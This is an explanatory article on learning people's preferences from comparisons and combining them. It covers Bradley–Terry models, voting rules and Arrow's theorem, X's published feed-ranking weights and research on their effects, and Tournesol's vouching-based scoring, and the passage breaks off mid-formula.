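# Combining learned models of people's preferences to make recommendations and collective decisions

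## How preferences are learned from judgements and combined across people

A preference model is a statistical model that learns from a person's past judgements, such as choices, ratings or clicks, to predict which of several options they would prefer. The idea comes from psychology, where Louis Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. Stanford University's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, lists that law and the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952 among the foundations of the methods now used to train language models. Combining many people's preferences into one decision is an older problem. Its mathematical study, social choice theory, grew out of an argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in late eighteenth-century France.

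Preference models can be used to make recommendations to one person or decisions for a group. A film service that has learned a subscriber's tastes can suggest something for that subscriber to watch tonight. A film club that has learned the tastes of all its members can use the models in their place, predicting how each member would rank next month's candidates and booking the film that ranks highest overall. The subscriber can ignore a bad suggestion, but the club's members have to accept the booking, and somebody has to decide how to settle their disagreements.

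In practice the two uses overlap. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that many machine-learning systems already contain a rule for settling disagreements, often one that nobody has examined. A ranking model trained on all users' clicks combines their preferences, whether or not its designers think of this as a vote.

### Learning one person's preferences

Preferences can be learned from several kinds of data. In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two options is better, and sometimes by how much. In a rating, a person scores one option on a scale. Clicks and purchases can also be used, although people don't make them in order to report a preference. Comparisons are popular because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can explain what makes it good (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice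 Perspectives*). Researchers often convert other data into pairwise comparisons. For example, a ranking of four options yields six comparisons.

Clicks are plentiful and easy to collect, but they are weaker evidence of what people prefer. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a smart pantry that records a person eating Doritos whenever they are on the shelf. The software would infer that the person likes Doritos, but they might prefer healthier food and be giving in to habit. Doctors' prescribing also shifts over the course of a day as they tire, so a model trained on all their decisions alike would learn the effects of fatigue as well as their medical judgement.

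Someone who carefully compares the same two films on Monday and on Friday may choose differently, so a useful model has to allow for some inconsistency. A random utility model does this by giving each option a value to the person and adding random noise. Procaccia (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI*, describes the person as drawing one utility for each option from that option's own distribution, then ranking the options by their draws. An option with a higher typical value usually ranks above one with a lower typical value, but not always.

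Models of this family differ in the shape of the noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, the most widely used, the probability of choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u(x) and u(y) are the two options' values. Suppose film x has a value of 2 to someone and film y a value of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of choosing x is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal values give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference enters the formula. Values of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons cannot reveal where a person's zero lies.

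The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses normally distributed noise instead. In Procaccia's version, the noise on each option has variance 1/2, so the noise on the difference between two options has variance 1. The probability of choosing x over y is then the area under a standard normal curve below u(x) − u(y), which is 84% when the difference is 1. This differs from 73% mostly because the two models scale utility differently. After rescaling, their curves stay within about one percentage point of each other.

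Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood means finding the values that make the recorded judgements most probable. For Bradley–Terry, each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the value of the chosen option minus the value of the rejected one, and the computer adjusts the values until the total penalty is as small as possible. Suppose someone chose x over y in 73 of 100 comparisons. If the model sets the two values equal, the penalties add up to 69.3. A gap of 1 in favour of x lowers the total to 58.3. A gap of 3 raises it to 85.9, because the 27 choices of y are very improbable under so large a gap and each adds a large penalty. The best gap is close to 1. Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* covers other methods, including Bayesian inference, which also estimates how uncertain each value is, and updating the values as new comparisons arrive,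 as Elo ratings do in chess.

A list of fitted values covers only options that somebody has already judged. To score new options, designers describe each option by its features and learn how much each feature matters. The simplest version is linear, u(x) = w·x, where x is now a list of the option's features and w is a list of their weights. The score u(x) is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. One club member might have fitted weights of −0.5 for each half hour of running time and +1.5 for a comedy. A two-hour comedy then scores −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and a one-hour documentary scores −1. The difference is 0.5, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that this member would choose the comedy 62% of the time, even if the member has never heard of either film.

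Generalising in this way has a drawback, which is clearest when a designer fits one set of weights to many people's answers. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for Bradley–Terry and each of a broad family of similar training methods, there are populations in which everyone prefers one response to another but the fitted linear score ranks the two the other way round. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons. If many comparisons push the weights in one direction, the best overall fit can misrank a pair that pushes them only weakly in another, even if nobody disagrees about that pair. A model fitted to everyone's answers is therefore not guaranteed to respect a unanimous preference. The populations were constructed for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how often the failure occurs in working systems.

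### Combining predictions

Suppose the film club has fitted a model for each member. It still needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice, ranking or score. Procaccia calls the whole sequence of collecting judgements, learning a model of each voter and aggregating the predictions "virtual democracy".

The club could average the predicted scores. An average reflects how strongly each member feels, but a single extreme score can change it a lot. Scores of 4, 5 and 9 average 6; if the 9 becomes 100, the average rises to 36.3. The median, or middle score, is 5 in both cases. Using the median protects the club against exaggeration, but it also means ignoring a member who really does feel that strongly.

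Another approach is to pool everybody's judgements and train one model on them as if they came from a single person. Pooling suits cases where each person has given only a few answers, but it treats their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That assumption is reasonable for spotting typing errors and much less so for questions of value.

The club could also ignore the scores and hold a vote using only each model's predicted ranking of the films. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the highest total wins. A majority winner, or Condorcet winner, is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. The Borda winner and the majority winner can differ even with only five voters and three options.

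| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A is the majority winner. Borda picks B, by 7 points to 6. Two of the five voters put A last, while nobody puts B lower than second. (A pooled Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each option and ample, evenly spread comparisons from these five people would also put B on top, since such training ranks options in Borda order.)

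Borda and Condorcet disagreed about which answer is better, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* their successors still do. Condorcet's approach counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins, while Borda's also counts the margins. In the encyclopedia's example, with 21 voters and four candidates, C beats B by 11 votes to 10 and beats the other two as well. However, all 21 voters prefer B to D, whereas only 14 prefer C to D, and this helps B to a Borda total of 44 against 38 for C. A one-vote majority seems a weak reason to reject B, but it is also odd to choose B over C when most voters prefer C.

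Different voting rules can choose different winners from the same set of rankings. *Voting Rules* (Procaccia and Singh, 2026) gives an example with 100 rankings of five options, in which the option with the most first places, the Borda winner, the majority winner and the winner by successive elimination are all different.

### What Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite proved

In the five-voter example, removing option C changes the Borda winner from B to A, even though all five voters prefer B to C. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two.

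In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid trouble of this sort. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their now standard form:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a group ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
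- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ordering of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, and on no other option. This condition has the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule can satisfy all five conditions. The Borda count breaks the last condition, as removing C showed, and majority voting breaks the second. If one voter ranks the options A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so there is no majority winner and no group ranking.

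The proof needs both of its main assumptions. The first is that people might rank the options in any order, which is often too pessimistic. If the options lie along a line, such as temperature or cost, and each person likes them less the further they are from a personal favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of people always yields a ranking, with the middle person's favourite at the top. The second assumption is that the rule receives only rankings. If an odd number of people instead give grades, such as "good" or "poor", and the group orders the options by median grade, the method meets all five conditions, restated for grades. However, this works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". When their thresholds differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again.

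Arrow assumed that voters report their rankings sincerely. In the five-voter example, A's three supporters have a reason to misreport theirs. If two of them report the ranking A, C, B, the totals become A 6, B 5 and C 4, and A wins. Borda knew of this weakness and is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that the weakness is general. Their theorem covers rules that choose one winner, without using chance, from three or more options, each of which would win under some set of ballots. If such a rule never rewards misreporting, it "must be dictatorial", according to a Stanford University glossary. Under any other rule of this kind, some voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot. The theorem does not measure how common those situations are, or how much the voter would need to know about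 the other ballots to exploit one.

Like Arrow's theorem, it assumes that people might rank the options in any order. The problem can again be avoided when people's preferences fall along a line. Suppose three members want the hall heated to 17, 20 and 24 degrees, and the club uses the median. The member who wants 24 gains nothing by demanding 40, because the median is still 20. If the club used the average, the same demand would raise the temperature from 20.3 to 25.7 degrees.

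When models cast the votes, people can still report strategically (give false judgements to move the collective result), but at an earlier stage, when they supply the judgements that train the models. A member who knows that the club will use Borda can rate the strongest rival film as the worst of all, and the member's model will then vote accordingly.

### Why scores need a common scale

Averaging scores gets around Arrow's theorem by using more information than rankings contain, but an average is meaningful only if a point represents the same strength of preference for everyone. Arrow doubted that it ever does, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem unless those strengths can also be compared between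 people.

Preference models fitted to different people are hard to combine because each model's unit is the amount of noise in that person's own answers. Suppose Ann chooses x over y 73% of the time, and Ben chooses y over x 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry gives Ann a gap of about 1 in favour of x and Ben a gap of about 3 in favour of y, so adding the two puts y ahead by about 2. Ben may care more than Ann does, or he may just be more consistent. A careful person with mild tastes can end up with larger numbers than a distracted person who has a great deal at stake.

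Pooling people's comparisons loses information about how strong their preferences are, even if everyone's values share a scale. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can split their choices between x and y in the same proportions and still differ in how much they would benefit from x. For example, in a town where half the people value x above y by 1 and the other half value y above x by 1, comparisons split evenly and neither option is better on average. In a second town, a third of the people value x above y by 6, and the rest value y above x by 1.1. The Bradley–Terry formula again predicts an almost exactly even split, but x is now better by about 1.3 points per person. No number of comparisons pooled in this way would distinguish the two towns. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can help, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, and so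 can recording how long people take to answer.

One simple remedy is to rescale everyone's scores to the same range, such as from 0 for a person's worst option to 1 for their best. Everyone then has the same potential influence on the total. This is more a decision about fairness than a measurement of how strongly people feel, because someone who finds all the films much alike gets the same range as someone who would find one of them unbearable.

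Theorists disagree about how important it is to solve this problem properly. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way out of Arrow's result. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), in the *Journal of Philosophy*, examines the older claim that social choice is impossible without comparing people's welfare, and concludes that it is plainly false when read narrowly but survives on a broader reading. For example, voting on rankings avoids comparing people's scores, but a Borda count still treats a one-place difference on one person's list as equal to a one-place difference on another's. This is a convention about how to weigh people against each other, even if it isn't called a comparison of welfare.

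### Where a result can go wrong

A model usually learns from the judgements of a small group and then predicts the preferences of a much larger one. The people in the small group may not resemble the people affected by the outcome. Collecting more judgements from the same group makes the estimate of that group's preferences more precise, but adds no information about people outside the group.

The results also depend on the questions annotators are asked. Annotators tire, and their later answers get worse. Stanford University warns that if a company shows them mostly long or controversial texts, it changes the aggregation rule implicit in the training, because an option's standing then depends on which other options it was compared with. Whoever draws up the list of options can also influence the result. In the five-voter example, no voter places A between B and C, so B and C are "clones"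 in voting theory, like two versions of one proposal. Without C, Borda picks A, so B's supporters could win by submitting a second, slightly worse version of B.

Scattered errors in predicting individual voters' preferences tend to cancel out in a large group, and the Borda count in particular is robust to them when the leading options are far apart. Errors do not cancel out when the models share them, as happens when the features leave out something that one group cares about. Every model of a member of that group will then be wrong in the same direction, and a high average accuracy across the whole population can make this hard to notice.

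A group that gets all of this right may still have to choose between A and B. Settling that choice requires an argument about whether the group should follow a bare majority or look for an option that few people mind. Better data would not settle it, because the five rankings were already known exactly.

False judgements are harder to deal with, because a lie looks the same in the data as an unusual taste. Annotators may answer falsely if they believe it will bring results they like. A false answer can also have wider effects in a learned model than in a ballot, where it distorts only one vote. A false comparison between two comedies shifts the model's weights on every feature in which they differ, which changes its predictions even for films that nobody has yet proposed.

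## Social media feeds ranked by predicted clicks, replies and likes

Social media companies record what their users do, train a model to predict what each user will do next, and rank posts by those predictions. They seldom ask users for a considered judgement. X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case because it published part of its ranking code in 2023 and added the weights from its working configuration on 13 August 2026.

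### How X builds a feed

When a user opens the "For You" feed, X's software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August code. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. A model called Phoenix finds others, from accounts the user doesn't follow, by comparing posts with a numerical summary of the user's past behaviour.

Phoenix then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user would like it, reply to it, copy its link, report it, or take any of dozens of other actions. The model learns from everybody's behaviour, but its predictions are personal because it takes the user's own history into account. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

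score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is the weight X gives that action, and so on. Suppose the candidate posts include a friend's holiday photos and a political argument, and only four actions matter. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are those X published in August.

| Action | Weight | Photos: probability | Photos: points | Argument: probability | Argument: points |
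|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.216 |
| Total | | | 0.147 | | 0.209 |

The argument ranks first, although this user is four times as likely to like the photos and five times as likely to dismiss the argument.

X then multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75, which would cut the argument's score to 0.157 and still leave it ahead. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, so that one prolific account doesn't fill the screen. The software can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place. About 35 posts reach the user.

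The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. After the August release, many people divided the weight on a report (−234) by the weight on a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), written for a Russian technology site, explains that X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the ranking without a very large weight. For example, a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025 points, and a 0.005% chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

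### Who decides what a reply is worth

Phoenix learns the probabilities from data, but people at X choose the weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the company kept the 2023 weights in a file separate from the code because it adjusts them so often. It changed them once soon after publishing them. The vendor PostEverywhere lists the April 2023 weights, which differ a good deal from those of August 2026.

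| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X has continued to change the weights. In July 2026 it began to favour posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, thought this change should not have been necessary. In the August code, a likely reply to a mutual's original post counts for 20 points instead of 5. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code. Both changes increased its size by exactly 10%,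 which looks much more like a manual adjustment than an estimate from data. By early December the weight was −55.72, and the weight on a like had risen to 0.708.

With these two new weights and the other two unchanged, the photos in the example score 0.176 and the argument scores 0.157. This reverses their order, although the user's predicted behaviour is the same.

Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) notes a comment in the code saying that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how rarely it happens. Data can show how rare an action is, but no amount of data on replies can establish how much a reply should count, because that depends on the feed's purpose. A company that wants conversation will weight replies heavily, and one that wants contented readers might give more weight to "not interested".

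Each feed on X ranks posts for one person, so X doesn't need a common scale for comparing different users' preferences. But applying the same weights to everyone assumes that an action means much the same whoever takes it. Some people like almost every post they read, while others like only a couple a year. Phoenix can learn how often each person likes posts, but the formula doesn't give a rare like extra weight for being more considered.

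Publishing the weights also shows authors which reactions to seek. X has responded by labelling posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to Mick, the software now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates, and according to X, a labelled post earns no points for predicted replies. The public code omits the last switch in the process, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty is active. Organised groups can also try to push a post down the feed by reporting it. Antipov writes that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, which makes sending a crowd to a post by direct link less effective. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports might still affect the model's training or X's moderation.

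Outsiders cannot check that the live site runs the published code. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported similar doubts about an earlier release in January, which contained much less. The August release included the weights and training code. In an interview quoted by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, said that people could run parts of the ranker themselves.

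### Why behaviour is a biased record of preference

Fatigue and habit can lead people to do things they don't want to do, and feeds make it even harder to infer what people want from their behavior. The formula gives a reply 5 points whether it is friendly or furious. Users can react only to posts the software shows them, so the record of their reactions contains little about what they would have enjoyed instead.

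Time spent looking at a post is especially ambiguous. In 2023 Narayanan welcomed the fact that Twitter's formula apparently didn't include it, because rewarding it would promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". The August 2026 code gives 0.004 points for each second a user is predicted to spend on a post, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, said that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long article is probably better evidence of interest than pausing at a car crash, but neither shows whether the reader was glad to have spent the time.

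Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a model to show what can go wrong when a platform wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take them away.

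The model gives each user a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes up time that would be worth W to the user if spent on something else. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, the item triggers the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

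A user's welfare, as judged by the reflective self, follows in three steps:

1. The reflective self wants a first item, then another with probability q, another with probability q², and so on. That adds up to 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net benefit of v − W.
2. Once it has had enough, the user leaves unless the last item has gripped the impulsive self. One unwanted item follows with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items. Each costs W and brings no benefit.
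3. The average length of a visit is therefore 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items, and its average net value is (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

The second term is added in the formula for the visit's length and subtracted in the formula for welfare, so more gripping content always lengthens the visit and makes it less worthwhile.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average. If p is 0.5, a visit lasts six items and is worth 4. The platform could lengthen the visit to nine items by finding more gripping material, which would raise p to 0.8 and lower the visit's value to 1. It could also reach nine items by finding material that stays interesting for longer, which would raise q to 0.875 and the value to 7. A company that measures only time on the site would see the same improvement in both cases.

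If the company kept raising p, visits would lengthen until p passed five-sixths, when the average visit would leave the user worse off than not visiting. A user who foresees this stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts, even though the company's figures would have shown them among its most satisfied customers.

In the paper's model, engagement can be a good guide, because longer visits do mean happier users when a change mainly affects q. The paper suggests that platforms use small amounts of other data to find out which kind of content they have. Its main philosophical assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, but somebody who planned to read for ten minutes and happily stayed for an hour might disagree. The model also doesn't determine how large p is on any real platform,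 which takes evidence from users.

### What Twitter's algorithm showed people

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected data in February 2023 from 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each person, and hid the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in a random order, without being told which tweets came from which feed.

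The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it already reflects the user's deliberate choice of whom to follow. If the algorithm's selection is angrier, that choice cannot fully explain the difference.

The tweets chosen by the ranking algorithm were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. By the usual convention in psychology, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The chosen tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08), though left-leaning users did not feel better about their own side. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and got similar results when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets.

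The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious when reading posts chosen by the algorithm, reasoning that companies select algorithms that bring users back. Readers did report feeling happier, but they also reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The survey also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Respondents did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict this if political posts appeal mainly to the impulsive self, but the audit did not test that mechanism directly.

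Milli and colleagues then created a third feed by ranking the collected tweets according to what each user said they wanted. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have reinforced users' existing views by showing them more posts they agreed with. This part of the analysis was exploratory and could only reorder tweets from the two existing feeds.

A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also found a mismatch between X's feed and its users' values. X showed more ragebait to people who called themselves Democrats, and it is unclear why. Ziv Epstein, a co-author, discussed the paper in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

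### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The audit measured reactions to single tweets over a few minutes. To find out whether a feed changes people's opinions, researchers have to assign feeds at random and measure opinions after a longer period. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran such an experiment with Meta's help during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they reported that moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months reduced the time they spent on the platforms but had no detectable effect on polarisation.

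*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that result. In 2023, the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative on several topics. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither group changed significantly in party identification or dislike of the other party.

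The difference between the two groups probably comes from whom they followed. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and many users followed them. Those accounts stayed in the chronological feed after the algorithm was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that kept X's algorithm but reordered its output. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. Feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer, on a 100-point scale, among people who saw fewer of these posts, and about two points colder among people who saw more. The paper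 compares this to roughly three years of change in the American population.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, led by Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, ran for longer and on more platforms. For six months around the same election, more than 9,000 people used an extension that either applied one of five alternative rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit or left their feeds unchanged. On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. The team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose by about a third of a minute, so a company can adopt a less divisive ranking without losing much of its users' time.

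The experiments suggest that ranking can move some political attitudes by a few points within weeks, but often moves others too little to detect. Each experiment changed the feeds of only some people, so none could measure what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed and politicians and journalists altered their posts in response.

### When a recommender changes the preferences it predicts

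X users in the 2023 experiment ended it with different accounts in their feeds and somewhat different opinions. Their later clicks would go into the training data as a record of their preferences, although the algorithm had helped to form those preferences.

Micah Carroll, one of the auditors of Twitter, studied this problem with Anca Dragan and others in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They were most concerned about systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period, because such a system can increase engagement by making its users easier to please. Suppose a person with varied interests engages with 60% of well-chosen posts. If the system instead shows ten posts on a single theme, the person might engage with only five, but acquire a taste for the theme and engage with 80% of the next 90 posts. Over 100 posts, catering to the original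 interests earns 60 reactions, and changing them earns 5 + 72 = 77. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever sequence of posts brings in more reactions.

A system that maximises only the next reaction has no incentive to change people's tastes, since it would predict a weaker reaction to the first post on a new theme than to another post it could show. It can still change their tastes by accident.

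Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. They train a model on records of past interactions to predict how preferences would develop under different recommenders. They then penalise a recommender when the predicted preferences depart from a "safe" baseline, such as how preferences would have developed without the system's influence. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulating users and still engaged them.

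Real preferences are much harder to track than simulated ones. Researchers can see clicks but not the tastes behind them, and a change in clicks might mean only that the system has offered different posts. People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as a new job or a war in the news, so estimating the recommender's effect requires a comparison group. But almost everyone on a large platform has received recommendations for years, so there is no record of how their preferences would have developed without them. Even a perfect measurement would not show which changes are bad. For example, someone may be grateful that a recommender gradually introduced them to jazz.

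### Surveys and user controls

Companies answer some of these criticisms by asking users directly what they think of what they see. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that the company asks viewers to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as well spent only if they give four or five. Few people respond, so YouTube trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. X can also insert a survey at the twelfth position in the feed. Surveys avoid some of the problems with clicks, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and the company still decides how much their answers count. Tournesol, a project that recommends videos using volunteers' careful comparisons, relies much more heavily on stated judgements.

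The other common reply is that users can adjust the feed themselves. Narayanan thought the heavy weight on negative feedback was good news, because users can improve their feeds by spending a little time pressing "not interested". But such buttons may do less than people expect. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation studied more than 20,000 YouTube users and estimated that "not interested" prevented about 11% of similar unwanted recommendations, while "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

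Some newer tools also give users control over the ranking rule. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky, which Stray and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built to let people inspect and change their own feed on the social network Bluesky. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a setting like this lets the reflective self decide before the impulsive self sees the next post, though it helps only the people who use it.

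### What European law requires

Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, argues that governments should stop taking companies at their word and require real transparency about their algorithms. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 already requires some transparency.

Article 27 applies to online platforms that use recommender systems, except those run by small firms. Their terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main parameters that determine what people see, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The terms must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the screen where the content appears.

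Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to analyse or predict characteristics such as a person's interests or behaviour. Many platforms offer a chronological list of posts from followed accounts. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make such an option easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop switching users back to the profiled feed.

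Neither article sets the weights or requires a company to make the feed that doesn't use profiling the default. A chronological feed also has an aggregation rule, since it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

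## Tournesol: volunteers' comparisons used to recommend videos

Tournesol is an open platform that recommends YouTube videos using people's deliberate judgements instead of their clicks. Volunteers choose two videos and say which one Tournesol should recommend more widely, and by how much. Anyone can create an account, but people don't need one to use Tournesol's browser extension, which adds the recommendations to YouTube's home page.

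Lê Nguyên Hoang, a co-founder of Tournesol, was a scientist at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and made science videos for YouTube. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang described growing concerned about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns, and spending a year of spare time building it with a few friends.

Tournesol's volunteers mainly judge which videos other people should see. They imagine themselves in the place of the recommendation algorithm, with a limited number of slots to fill, so someone who mostly watches cat videos can still rank a lecture on vaccines above them. Comparing two videos takes more effort than pressing "like". Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Tournesol*, accept that the extra effort may drive some volunteers away, but think it may produce more thoughtful judgements.

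Since September 2023 a program called Solidago has turned the comparisons into scores. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe its six steps:

1. Give each user a trust score.
2. Convert trust into a voting right on each video the user has rated.
3. Fit a personal model to each user's comparisons.
4. Put everyone's scores on a common scale.
5. Combine them into one score per video.
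6. Convert that score into a number between −100 and 100 for display.

The design builds on WeBuildAI, in which models of a food charity's stakeholders vote on donations. Unlike WeBuildAI, which had a fixed list of participants, Tournesol lets anyone register. One person could therefore open a thousand accounts, and the first two steps are mainly meant to limit the damage this could cause.

### Trust and voting rights

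A user who validates an email address at a trusted domain starts with a trust score of 1. Trusted domains are those where outsiders can't easily obtain many addresses, such as the World Health Organization's but not Proton Mail's. Everyone else starts at 0 and gains trust only if another user vouches that they are a real person with a single active account.

Someone who has vouched for k people passes each of them 1/(k + 5) of their own trust, and Solidago multiplies this by a decay factor β of 0.8. It adds up what each user receives, caps the total at 1, and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The 5 stands for five imaginary people for whom everybody vouches. Because of them, a second vouch lowers the value of the first only from 1/6 to 1/7. Otherwise it would halve that value, and users would hesitate to vouch for newcomers.

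If a professor with a trust of 1 vouches only for a student, the student receives a trust of 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. If the student then vouches for a cousin, the cousin receives about 0.018. A user has some trust only if a chain of vouches connects them to someone with a trusted email address.

Hoang and colleagues prove a limit on how much trust one person can create in this way. If Solidago ignored all of a user's vouches, the trust scores of everyone on the platform would change by a total of at most

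β / (1 − β) × (that user's own trust),

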